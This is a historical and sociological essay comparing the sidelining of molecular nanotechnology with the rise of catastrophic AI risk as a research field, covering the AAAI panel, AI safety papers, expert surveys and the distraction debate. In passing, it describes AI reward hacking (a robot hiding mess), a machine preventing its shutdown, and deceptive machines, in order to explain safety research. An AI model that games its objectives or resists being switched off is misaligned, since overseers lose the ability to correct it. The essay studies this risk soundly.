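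Bennett and Sarewitz estimated that the NSF committed about $10 million to research on social implications in the NNI's first four years, less than 0.4 per cent of the $2.7 billion that all agencies spent on nanotechnology. By law, the Human Genome Project had to spend 5 per cent on such research. Representatives Brad Sherman and Chris Bell proposed the same share for nanotechnology, which would have come to about $36 million in the first year, but the House committee voted the proposal down.

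Official recognition had at first produced little research on social implications. The briefing paper quotes a National Academy review which found that the NSF had invited proposals on the subject in 2001, received few and funded none. Social scientists had to compete with physicists and engineers before panels that included no social scientists. After the Act passed, the NSF opened a competition in August 2004 for a Center for Nanotechnology in Society, worth about $2.6 million a year for five years. Arizona State University, where Bennett and Sarewitz worked, later won one of the awards.

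Congress also addressed more distant risks in the Act. It ordered a study of safeguards that covered self-replicating machines, and it told the programme to consider artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". Bennett and Sarewitz trace the language on artificial intelligence to a single representative. The Act listed the distant risks as topics for one study, but gave the nearer ones a continuing research programme. Congress also requested guidelines on self-replicating machines while dropping the study that might have shown whether anyone could build them.

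Bennett and Sarewitz speculated about why feeling against Drexler and Joy was so strong. If self-replicating machines could escape control, there would be a strong case for giving up some lines of research, as Joy had urged, and most scientists could not contemplate this. "Because relinquishment is unthinkable", they wrote, "self-replication must be deemed impossible." This does not explain Smalley's disbelief, which predated Joy's essay. Researchers could also have accepted that the machines might be possible and argued for safety rules, as Foresight did.

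### Nordmann's case against speculative ethics

*The New Atlantis* predicted in 2004 that universities would soon employ professional "nanoethicists" to point out dangers. By 2007 nanoethicists had their own journal, *NanoEthics*. In its first year, the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued there that many of them were studying the wrong things.

Nordmann's paper *If and Then* describes a mistake in reasoning. An ethicist begins with a conditional statement, for example that if medicine ever ends ageing, society will have to decide whether it may withhold the treatment from anyone. This may be true without giving anyone a reason to act. Later in the argument the "if" drops out, and the ethicist treats the end of ageing as something to prepare for now. People who doubt that it will happen then seem callous about the lives at stake, even though they have only questioned a prediction. Nordmann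 held that ethical attention is scarce, and that giving it to incredible futures takes it away from what laboratories and companies are doing now.

Nordmann's objection, unlike Smalley's, did not depend on assemblers being impossible. He could leave that question open and still say that nobody had yet given ethicists a good enough reason to work on them.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that the issue of speculation was a distraction. She thought ethicists should work on whatever does most to promote what is valuable, even if it is not the most current or probable issue. She argued that a rule against speculative cases would leave scientists without ethical guidance on where their research might lead, and would exclude some of the most important ethical projects. Armin Grunwald, who works on technology assessment, took a middle position in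 2010. He agreed that far-off scenarios are a poor basis for ethical advice, but thought philosophers could usefully explore them to clarify what people hope and fear.

Nordmann was right that sliding from "if" to "when" is a mistake, and Roache's reply doesn't change that. But Nordmann's advice works only if somebody can tell which futures are incredible. The House committee similarly wanted scholars to consider how feasible their scenarios were, so it asked for ethics research to be done alongside technical research. Congress then removed the study that would have assessed whether the most disputed scenario was feasible.

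Nordmann's complaint fits grey goo well, and Drexler came close to making it himself. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004), he called the scenario "an obsolete distraction". He and Chris Phoenix had argued in a technical paper that factories without self-replicating machines would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to do the hard engineering that a runaway replicator requires. Designers had begun to abandon small replicators more than ten years earlier, but the public kept discussing them. Drexler still held that physical law does not forbid such machines. He regretted the catchy name and wished he had described desktop factories sooner.

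Drexler now saw the chief danger as "what people choose to do with powerful new technologies" in a world of economic and strategic competition, such as making weapons that do not replicate. He had warned about abuse since 1986, but he now put it well ahead of accidents. Of the topics the House bill listed for its safety study, the distribution of molecular manufacturing development seems closest to this concern, because it bears on who would control the technology. The Act left that topic out but kept escaped replicators.

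### The National Research Council widens its question

The National Research Council (NRC), which carries out studies for the National Academies, took on the feasibility study. Its committee held a workshop in February 2005 and published its findings in chapter 5 of the NRC report *A Matter of Size* (2006).

The committee answered Congress's question in a few paragraphs. Self-assembly was feasible for materials and simple devices because manufacturers already used it to make products such as semi-permeable membranes and medical sensors. The committee then chose to address the broader question of whether anyone could make manufacturing systems that build complex products from many components with molecular precision.

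The committee had a technical reason for going further. Simple self-assembly cannot correct errors, so the chance of a faulty product rises with the number of parts. If each step fails with probability p, a product that needs N steps comes out perfect with probability (1 − p)^N, which is roughly e^(−pN) when p is small. With one failure per million steps, about 37 per cent of products needing a million steps would be perfect, compared with about one in 22,000 of those needing ten million. Useful manufacturing of complicated things therefore needs extra machinery to restrict how parts move or to remove bad ones, as living cells do. The committee could find no "bright line" between self-assembly and these more elaborate processes.

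The committee also found experiments relevant to Drexler's proposal. Researchers had used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which has a tip sharp enough to act on single atoms, to carry out every step of a simple chemical reaction. Others had removed chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface to insert single phosphorus atoms in their place. The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning matter at the atomic scale. But these experiments were slow and very difficult, and a factory for large objects would need very high speed, very few errors and almost perfect energy efficiency.

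The committee reached no verdict on whether such a factory could ever work. It wrote that Drexler's arguments used accepted scientific knowledge, but that many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated experimentally, which made them hard to evaluate. Calculating that a structure would be stable does not show how to build it. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and to current studies of "space elevators". Engineers eventually built the rockets, so the comparison leaves the outcome open.

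The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency such systems might reach, or which research path would be best. It advised funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theoretical models, and suggested small "proof-of-principle" studies with immediate value of their own.

Both sides of the 2003 argument misjudged what a study would do. The New Atlantis hoped that one would settle the matter "once and for all", which this one could not do. Tinker expected a pile of Drexler's papers. The committee instead gave an outside judgement that the theory did not obviously violate known science, and stated clearly what the theory lacked. This fell short of the timetable and research agenda in Wu's amendment, although the committee's reasons suggest that it could not honestly have supplied a timetable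 under either wording.

### Whether exclusion held the field back

Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, blamed his field's troubles on the leaders of a "funding coalition," who he said had narrowed the meaning of "nanotechnology" to exclude the original vision. Several years after the NRC's review, The New Atlantis reported that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, or even to the basic experiments the NRC had called for.

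IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology* accepted that the story of backroom politics might be true, but doubted that a lack of funding explained why the experiments had not been done. American law did not bind other countries, and at least 49 of them had national nanotechnology programmes by 2011, according to *The Seventh Assessment of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2023) by PCAST, the US president's council of science advisers. If molecular manufacturing had offered an obvious first step, one of those countries might have taken it. But many of their governments were following the American example and may have copied its definition of nanotechnology too, which weakens this argument.

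Luke Muehlhauser looked for other causes while working for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted lessons for the young field of research on risks from advanced AI. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) compares molecular nanotechnology with cryonics, the practice of preserving people at low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Both fields grew very slowly. Their advocates sought a popular audience before doing much technical work, and they spoke dismissively about scientists in the neighboring fields of chemistry and cryobiology, respectively. Those scientists resented the publicity, wrongly suspected that it had brought in a lot of money, and then did what Muehlhauser calls boundary work.

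Cryobiologists apparently went further than chemists. According to a cryonics advocate, whose account Muehlhauser warns may be biased, they changed the rules of their professional societies to keep cryonicists out, threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, and called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue.

Muehlhauser wrote that doubts about whether the technologies could work might entirely explain the slow growth, and that he was "very uncertain" whether the hostility had made much difference. (He dates the NNI to 2003, the year of its statute, but it began in 2000.) His comparison is also limited because it includes two fields that failed to grow and none that grew despite insulting neighbouring fields. Nanotechnology does not fit the pattern perfectly, since Drexler published a paper in a scientific journal five years before his popular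 book, although his technical textbook came six years after it.

The NRC's findings suggest how the two explanations fit together. Drexler's programme had theory but few experiments, so an ordinary, unprejudiced grant panel had grounds to reject it. Researchers who expected rejection, and perhaps ridicule, had little reason to attempt the first experiments. The exclusion therefore probably prevented some cheap early tests that might have produced evidence for or against the idea. There is much less reason to think it prevented a working molecular factory, because the gap between those tests and a factory was enormous.

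Related research also continued under other names. Open Philanthropy found that academics paid little explicit attention to atomically precise manufacturing, the later name for Drexler's goal, but that supporting fields such as DNA nanotechnology and scanning probe microscopy were active. The phosphorus experiments that the NRC described have advanced considerably. In December 2025 the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing reported in *Nature* an 11-qubit quantum processor based on phosphorus atoms placed in silicon with a scanning tunnelling microscope. This atomically precise fabrication is useful, but making a few tiny structures on a chip is very different from a desktop factory that turns out large products cheaply.

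The NNI's broad definition succeeded on its own terms. PCAST credits nanotechnology with contributions to mRNA vaccines, batteries and microelectronics, and counted more than 3,700 American nanotechnology companies in 2017. In 2023 it recommended that Congress end or substantially revise the 2003 Act because the field had matured. These successes show that the funding produced valuable research, but they aren't evidence either way on whether Drexler was right.

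### Five steps from a name to a budget

Nobody seems to have planned the whole exclusion of molecular manufacturing, and some of the people involved had sound scientific reasons for their actions. The steps also overlapped, but describing them separately makes them easier to look for in disputes about AI.

1. **Claim the name.** Researchers adopt a popular word and give it a wider meaning, as they did when they defined nanotechnology by size. The people who made the word popular then have to find another.
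2. **Contest credibility.** Opponents argue about whether the rival's idea works, and also about whether the rival counts as a scientist. Smalley did both in his letters to Drexler.
3. **Rewrite the scope.** Somebody changes the official list of subjects. Here it took the replacement of "manufacturing" with "self-assembly" in one clause.
4. **Direct the money.** Agencies fund what the list covers. People outside it then lack the results that they would need to get back in.
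5. **Put a nearer risk in place of the distant one.** Officials can say truthfully that they take danger seriously, because they are paying for work on toxic particles. The distant risk remains unexamined, and whether that is a sensible priority or a serious oversight depends on evidence that nobody has been paid to collect.

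## How catastrophic AI risk became an accepted research subject

In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers proposed telling the public that machines were unlikely to escape human control. In 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Molecular manufacturing never made a comparable recovery, although it and catastrophic AI risk both gained their early followings through a few enthusiasts outside the universities and a frightening story about machines.

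### Warnings from outside the universities

Concern about catastrophic AI risk is almost as old as the field. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), name Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky among the scientists who raised it. They credit Wiener with stating the central problem in 1960, which is that people might set a machine's objectives badly and, if the machine is more intelligent than they are, might be unable to predict or reverse what it does.

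The first people to make a career of studying catastrophic AI risk mostly worked outside mainstream AI research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000. (Transformer covers AI, and its main funder also funds much AI safety work.) Many prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's writings, including a long work of Harry Potter fan fiction, brought them into the field. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published the paperclip maximiser thought experiment, in which an AI pursues the harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips until it has used up everything people need.

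The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that most academics dismissed catastrophic AI risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work internally, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

Drexler's movement began much as AI risk did, with popular writing, a small non-profit and irritated scientists in neighbouring fields. Muehlhauser suspected that such beginnings had held back molecular nanotechnology. If so, they don't permanently keep a subject out of accepted research, because AI risk began the same way and was eventually accepted.

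### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research commissioned the panel in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field. AAAI asked it to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Oren Etzioni, but not Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Ray Kurzweil. After months of email and telephone calls, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975.

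The chairs' interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), was published that August. It described the panel as sceptical about large-scale loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of computers designs a more intelligent one. One group suggested explaining to outsiders why scientists felt comfortable, and shifting attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Other groups discussed some of these, such as privacy, malicious software that learns, and legal liability when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake.

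The chairs were doing boundary work when they attributed the sense of urgency to "non-experts" and grouped futurists with science-fiction writers. But the panel had reviewed earlier writing on the subject, and it left the question open. Some members wanted research to define an intelligence explosion properly and estimate how likely it was. Members also generally supported work on verifying what complex systems might do. Smalley, by contrast, treated Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as an admission of defeat.

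The panel's weakness was that it published so little of its reasoning. The only support its interim report gives for the low likelihood of disaster is a remark that progress had been gradual and had disappointed many AI scientists. Although this was a fair description of the field in 2009, it was a poor basis for reassurance about the long term.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Bart Selman, the other chair, recalled that the members had felt no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside AI alarmist. Since then, he wrote, "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years. He also pointed to heavy commercial investment and to deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data. Deep learning's success had surprised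 the profession, and many researchers had already given up on neural networks by then.

### Bostrom's book and the open letter

In *Superintelligence*, published in 2014 when opinion was already changing, Bostrom argued that an AI far more capable than people could have disastrous effects, and that work on controlling it should start well in advance. Dafoe and Russell point out that he explicitly did not claim that researchers were "on the threshold of a big breakthrough in artificial intelligence". Critics could therefore be right that such machines were many decades away without refuting him.

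Researchers gathered in Puerto Rico in January 2015 for a meeting that *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls a landmark. Many of them signed an open letter that year on making AI "robust and beneficial". The letter recommended research on how to gain the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls", and cited the AAAI panel as a forerunner. People who feared extinction and people who only wanted reliable software could both sign it without settling what the pitfalls were, which made its wording a boundary object in Star and Griesemer's sense.

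Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016. Another Asilomar conference, in January 2017, produced a set of principles that several thousand AI researchers signed.

### Turning distant fears into experiments

A letter could make the subject respectable, but it didn't give graduate students in machine learning specific problems to work on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) provided some. Four of its six authors worked at Google Brain or OpenAI. The paper dealt with accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

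"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" traces some accidents to a badly chosen objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase (a negative side effect), and one rewarded for seeing no mess may cover the mess up (reward hacking). In other cases the objective is right but impractical to check constantly, so the robot must learn from occasional human judgements which stray objects are rubbish and which are somebody's phone (scalable oversight). The last two problems arise during learning. A robot may try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or it may apply behaviour learned on a factory floor to an office, where it does damage (distributional shift).

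Amodei and colleagues then treated each problem as an engineering problem. To prevent side effects, for example, a designer might subtract a penalty for changing the world, measured as the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between its present state and its initial state. But a robot trained this way would also resist changes made by people or nature. A better penalty compares the world with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, though "nothing" is hard to define for a robot carrying a heavy box. Researchers can program both penalties and test which one fails.

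"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" draws several boundaries. Its introduction says that discussing accidents does not require "extreme scenarios" about superintelligence, and that invoking them can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". A section on related efforts groups Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes under the heading "Futurist Community" and describes the work of Yudkowsky's institute as more philosophical. The same section lists privacy, fairness, security, deliberate abuse, transparency and economic policy as related problems. Amodei and colleagues call research on these problems urgent and promising, but present their own five problems as the technical core.

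"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" kept a link to more distant fears by arguing that practical work on current systems would probably help against both short-term and long-term risks. Two of its authors had already written informally about AI safety. Roytburg and Miller describe the paper as turning the philosophers' concerns into practical problems. They relate side effects to the paperclip maximiser, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's deceptive machines, and scalable oversight to the supervision of a superintelligence.

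The translation gave machine-learning researchers problems they could work on with ordinary tools, and results that colleagues could check without first deciding whether AI might cause human extinction. In 2006, the National Research Council had similarly recommended that work on molecular manufacturing include small experiments linked to the theory and useful in themselves. Researchers in Drexler's field lacked the means to run many of these experiments, but an AI researcher needed only a computer and a simulated robot.

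The drawback was that the paper's definitions excluded much of the original worry. Using AI to build a weapon is not an "accident" in the paper's sense, because the system works as intended. The paper mentions only briefly, in a discussion of side effects, that a machine might stop people from switching it off, and Amodei and colleagues said only that the risk of larger accidents was "more difficult to gauge". Experiments on simple robots couldn't measure that risk either, because a penalty that keeps a simulated robot from breaking vases may fail with a system clever enough to find a way round it.

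Later researchers partly reversed the earlier narrowing of the field. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues added monitoring and systemic effects, including cyberattacks made worse by AI.

### What Etzioni asked the AAAI fellows

Acceptance was far from complete in 2016. Etzioni, who had served on the AAAI panel and now headed the Allen Institute for AI, thought the press was giving Bostrom's fears too much weight. That March, AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it had honoured for long and significant contributions. Its only question was when "we" would achieve superintelligence, defined in Bostrom's words as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

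AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41 per cent.

| Answer | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Within a decade | None |
| Between 10 and 25 years from now | 7.5% |
| Later than 25 years from now | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni counted anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By that definition, 92 per cent of the fellows thought superintelligence was too remote to foresee, the news site BioEdge reported. *MIT Technology Review* published his article in September as "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". It included anonymous comments from fellows, one of whom called Bostrom "a professional scare monger".

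Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni had not asked the experts in his poll about a threat. Russell had taken part, answered "more than 25 years", and been counted among the unworried. They suggested that the same data could have carried the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". They also argued that a danger can be important even if it is decades away, as the catastrophic risks of climate change are.

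They also cited Bostrom's own poll, run with the philosopher Vincent Müller and published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. It went to the 100 most-cited AI researchers, among others, and did ask about consequences. By Dafoe and Russell's account, more than half of the respondents in that group saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. This figure also needs careful reading, because it counts merely bad outcomes along with existential catastrophe.

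Etzioni apologised for quoting a fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but maintained that claims about risk should rest on data, which he had tried to provide. His data were reasonable evidence that senior researchers thought superintelligence was a long way off, but had no bearing on whether the subject deserved study. Another 2016 survey asked AI researchers about that and, according to AI Impacts, nearly half wanted more safety research, while 11 per cent thought such research already had too high a priority.

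### How wording changes the answers

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the largest survey of this kind since then in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). In October 2023 they questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most respondents, 68 per cent, thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of this group saw at least a 5 per cent chance of something extremely bad.

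Wording had much larger effects on dates. Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave a combined forecast of even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. The researchers could not explain the gap. Even on the question about tasks, respondents put even odds 17 years away when asked to name a year for a given probability, and 34 years away when asked to name a probability for a given year. Etzioni's result came from a single question with four answer options, so it could not show whether different wording would have changed the answers.

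Grace and colleagues published their survey in 2025, but respondents answered it in 2023, and their answers are already outdated. They thought AI had at least an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, which coding agents can now do.

Concern about existential risk was much lower in the 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which asked for a single greatest worry, than in the survey by Grace and colleagues, which let people rate extinction by itself. The 2023 statement on extinction had self-selected signatories and gave no probability, so it shows that prominent people were willing to endorse the concern publicly but not how common it was.

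The surveys also suggest that the subject gained standing without a large change in researchers' views. Between 2016 and 2023, when AI safety grew fastest, the typical researcher became little more convinced of its most dramatic premise, an intelligence explosion. Grace and colleagues asked whether the argument for one was broadly correct, and the median answer was "even chance" in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of reaching human level. Opinion may have shifted more between the AAAI panel and 2016, when nobody was asking these questions in the same form.

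### A field built on forums, prizes and career advice

In 2021, *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* still described AI safety as a nascent community with no conference of its own, though it held regular workshops at the major AI conferences. *Building the field of AI safety* says the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025. It attributes much of this growth to deliberate recruitment and training, but it is also an appeal for people to take up such work.

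In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how this community sustains itself. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of producing knowledge and deciding what counts as knowledge. The study examined four places where this happens: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) classifies the study as an ethnography, a close description of practices. The study does not measure how many people entered the field by each route.

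Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who wants to do good. The student joins a campus group that reads *Superintelligence*, follows debates on the community's forums, chooses a career to match, and takes a job building language models while reading safety papers in the evenings. Each step leads to the next, and none requires a university to recognise the subject. Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive add urgency, and organisers offer prize money for work on problems they consider important. Members spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, carrying their ideas well beyond the community.

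*Epistemic Norms* highlights the study's finding that members rely heavily on trust and reputation, which could lead everyone to think alike. Transformer gives the example of the AI Alignment Forum, a selective discussion site that researchers can join only by earning the trust of existing members. Working on alignment professionally is not enough. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in ordinary venues, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from this world keep rediscovering existing methods.

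Safety researchers had sound reasons for avoiding journals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time at the current pace of AI. Machine-learning researchers of every kind now post papers before review, and overworked reviewers have been delegating reviews to ChatGPT. Some safety research still went through peer review. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 papers that matched only their safety keywords at twelve peer-reviewed conferences between 2020 and 2025.

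Ahmed both studies and criticizes the community. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed described forum users advising one another not to mention links to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much of the field's funding. The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. The issue's editors told Hendrix that they had collected papers about power in AI that other venues had rejected, often because reviewers found them too negative. The contributors then reviewed one another's work. Like the community Ahmed studied, these researchers, who felt shut out by computer science, had found a way around its gatekeepers, and their review process is open to the same suspicion of like-mindedness.

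Eric Drexler has joined the critics, arguing that AI safety researchers assume, almost as dogma, that any sufficiently capable system will resemble an animal with a will to survive, though no AI system has evolved under the pressures that gave animals that will. "Possibilities have been mistaken for inevitabilities", he writes, which is close to what Nordmann said about the ethics of nanotechnology.

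### Why AI risk got in and molecular manufacturing did not

Four differences between the two cases could explain the different outcomes, but the evidence for them is uneven.

| | Molecular manufacturing | Catastrophic AI risk | Evidence that it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working systems | Nobody had built an assembler | AI was in wide use and kept improving | Documented by a participant |
| Ordinary experiments | Proposed in 2006, with no federal money to follow | Possible on existing systems | Documented for the research agenda, inferred for acceptance |
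| Private patrons | Kept a small field alive | Paid for training, organisations and research | Probable for growth, unproven for acceptance |
| Founders who shared the concern | The founder of Zyvex believed in the machines | Founders of several leading laboratories took the danger seriously | Mostly conjecture |

Working systems are the best-supported explanation, because Selman was there and named them as the main reason his colleagues changed their minds. But his account is one person's recollection, and Bostrom's book came out in the same years, so nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the systems from that of Bostrom's argument. Forecasts fit Selman's explanation. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, the expected date for machines that outperform people at every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then came thirteen years closer in the year ChatGPT appeared. Selman's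 slides also include a task that machines could not yet do. Given a sentence, credited to Etzioni, about a large ball that crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", the machine had to say which object was made of Styrofoam. Chatbots now answer such questions easily.

Private money alone does not explain why AI risk gained acceptance and molecular nanotechnology did not. Muehlhauser reports that philanthropists also kept molecular nanotechnology going. AI risk attracted far more private money, but some donors presumably gave because the subject was already becoming respectable.

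The influence of the founders is harder still to establish. The philosopher Émile Torres told Hendrix that Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg founded DeepMind because of ideas they had encountered in the movement around superintelligence, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI has credited Yudkowsky with inspiring him. Torres spent ten years in that movement and now opposes it, and so is well informed but partisan. According to Transformer, DeepMind gave alignment researchers more money, time and prestige than a university could, which is a plausible way for the founders to have had influence. Torres's further claim that almost nobody would now be discussing human-level AI without these ideologies is speculative.

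Supporters of US nanotechnology could dismiss the assembler and keep their budgets because their research did not depend on it. A company that tells investors it will build machines more capable than people can't as easily dismiss the dangers of such machines as science fiction. This difference may also matter, though no study has tested this.

Muehlhauser's history of bioethics suggests that the AI profession may have given up influence over the study of distant risks in 2009. In the 1960s, American doctors regarded new ethical questions, such as those about heart transplants, as a distraction from medicine. Theologians and philosophers studied them with foundation money, and had already done the work when courts and government commissions wanted experts a decade later. The AAAI panel likewise steered attention towards nearer problems and left the distant ones largely to people outside the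 profession. Those people had been working on answers for twenty years when ChatGPT led politicians to ask about extinction.

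## Arguments used to rule a risk out of research

In 2023 politicians in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament were discussing whether AI could end humanity. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how the public judges risks, observes that some critics wanted to set the subject aside and talk about AI's immediate risks. According to *WHO and artificial intelligence*, an article on global health policy, critics say such dramatic predictions are too speculative, hide political motives and distract from current harms. People often make these complaints together, but each depends on different evidence. Some people who fear extinction argue that every other harm should come second, and some engineers doubt that ethics research leads to anything they can build.

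### The distraction argument

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Torben Swoboda and six colleagues, summarises the editorial's two complaints. The first is that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race one another, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, have made similar objections.

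The argument is strongest when it concerns institutions. A legislature has limited committee time and a foundation has a fixed budget, so each must choose which risks to address. Roytburg and Miller call the feared result "deferred justice", in which fair treatment for marginalised communities waits until someone has dealt with the speculative risks.

Swoboda and colleagues broke the argument into two steps. The first is that talk of extinction has effects such as more investment in AI and more power for executives. The second is that these effects draw attention away from present harm. They found little support for either. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives are prominent in the politics of many industries, and tobacco and energy executives usually played risks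 down.

Their evidence on legislation was weaker. They pointed out that Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, but he signed a law on catastrophic risk in September 2025, so the example no longer shows much. They also conceded that some trade-offs exist, since removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent a loss of control. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

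The most direct test is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and recorded their hypotheses in advance. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

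Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and thought immediate harm more likely. The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. There was some sign of distraction in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

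This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. Wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result, since Hoes called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper, as *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* notes.

But the title of Hoes and Gilardi's paper claims more than the experiments can support. Participants read a few headlines once and answered immediately, whereas critics worry about the effects of years of coverage. Participants could also rate every risk nine out of ten, but a funder dividing a budget has to give less to one risk to give more to another. Hoes and Gilardi did not study grants, legislation, newspaper space or young researchers' career choices. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human traits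 to AI, also concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes made the more careful claim that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

Warnings about extinction may not hold the public's attention well enough to draw much of it away from other subjects. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argued that campaigns about extinction had failed to produce lasting public pressure, while messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern. Officials and donors, who control the money, may respond differently.

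### Speculation and events without precedent

Mitchell told the newspaper *El País* in April 2024 that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative". *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes an earlier *Washington Post* article that called it "a purely hypothetical risk". The serious version of this complaint is that there is no accepted method for estimating the risk. AI has never caused an extinction, so nobody can calculate a rate from past cases. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and Yann LeCun disagree wildly about the danger, and Swoboda and colleagues note that at least one set of leading experts must therefore be fundamentally wrong. An accepted method would presumably have narrowed the gap.

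Mitchell also argued that the claim was false because a superintelligent system would care about human values. That prediction about a machine nobody has built is as speculative as the claim Mitchell was disputing.

Other fields study events that have not happened. In the early 1970s, no reactor of the type common in American power stations had melted down, so engineers working for the US government divided a meltdown into stages: a pipe breaks (A), the emergency cooling fails (B) and the containment building leaks (C). The chance of the whole sequence is P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B), and the engineers could estimate many of these terms from records of ordinary pipes and pumps. Their report, published in 1975, identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island four years later. Before the accident, an official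 review found that the report greatly understated the uncertainty in its numbers but supported its general method.

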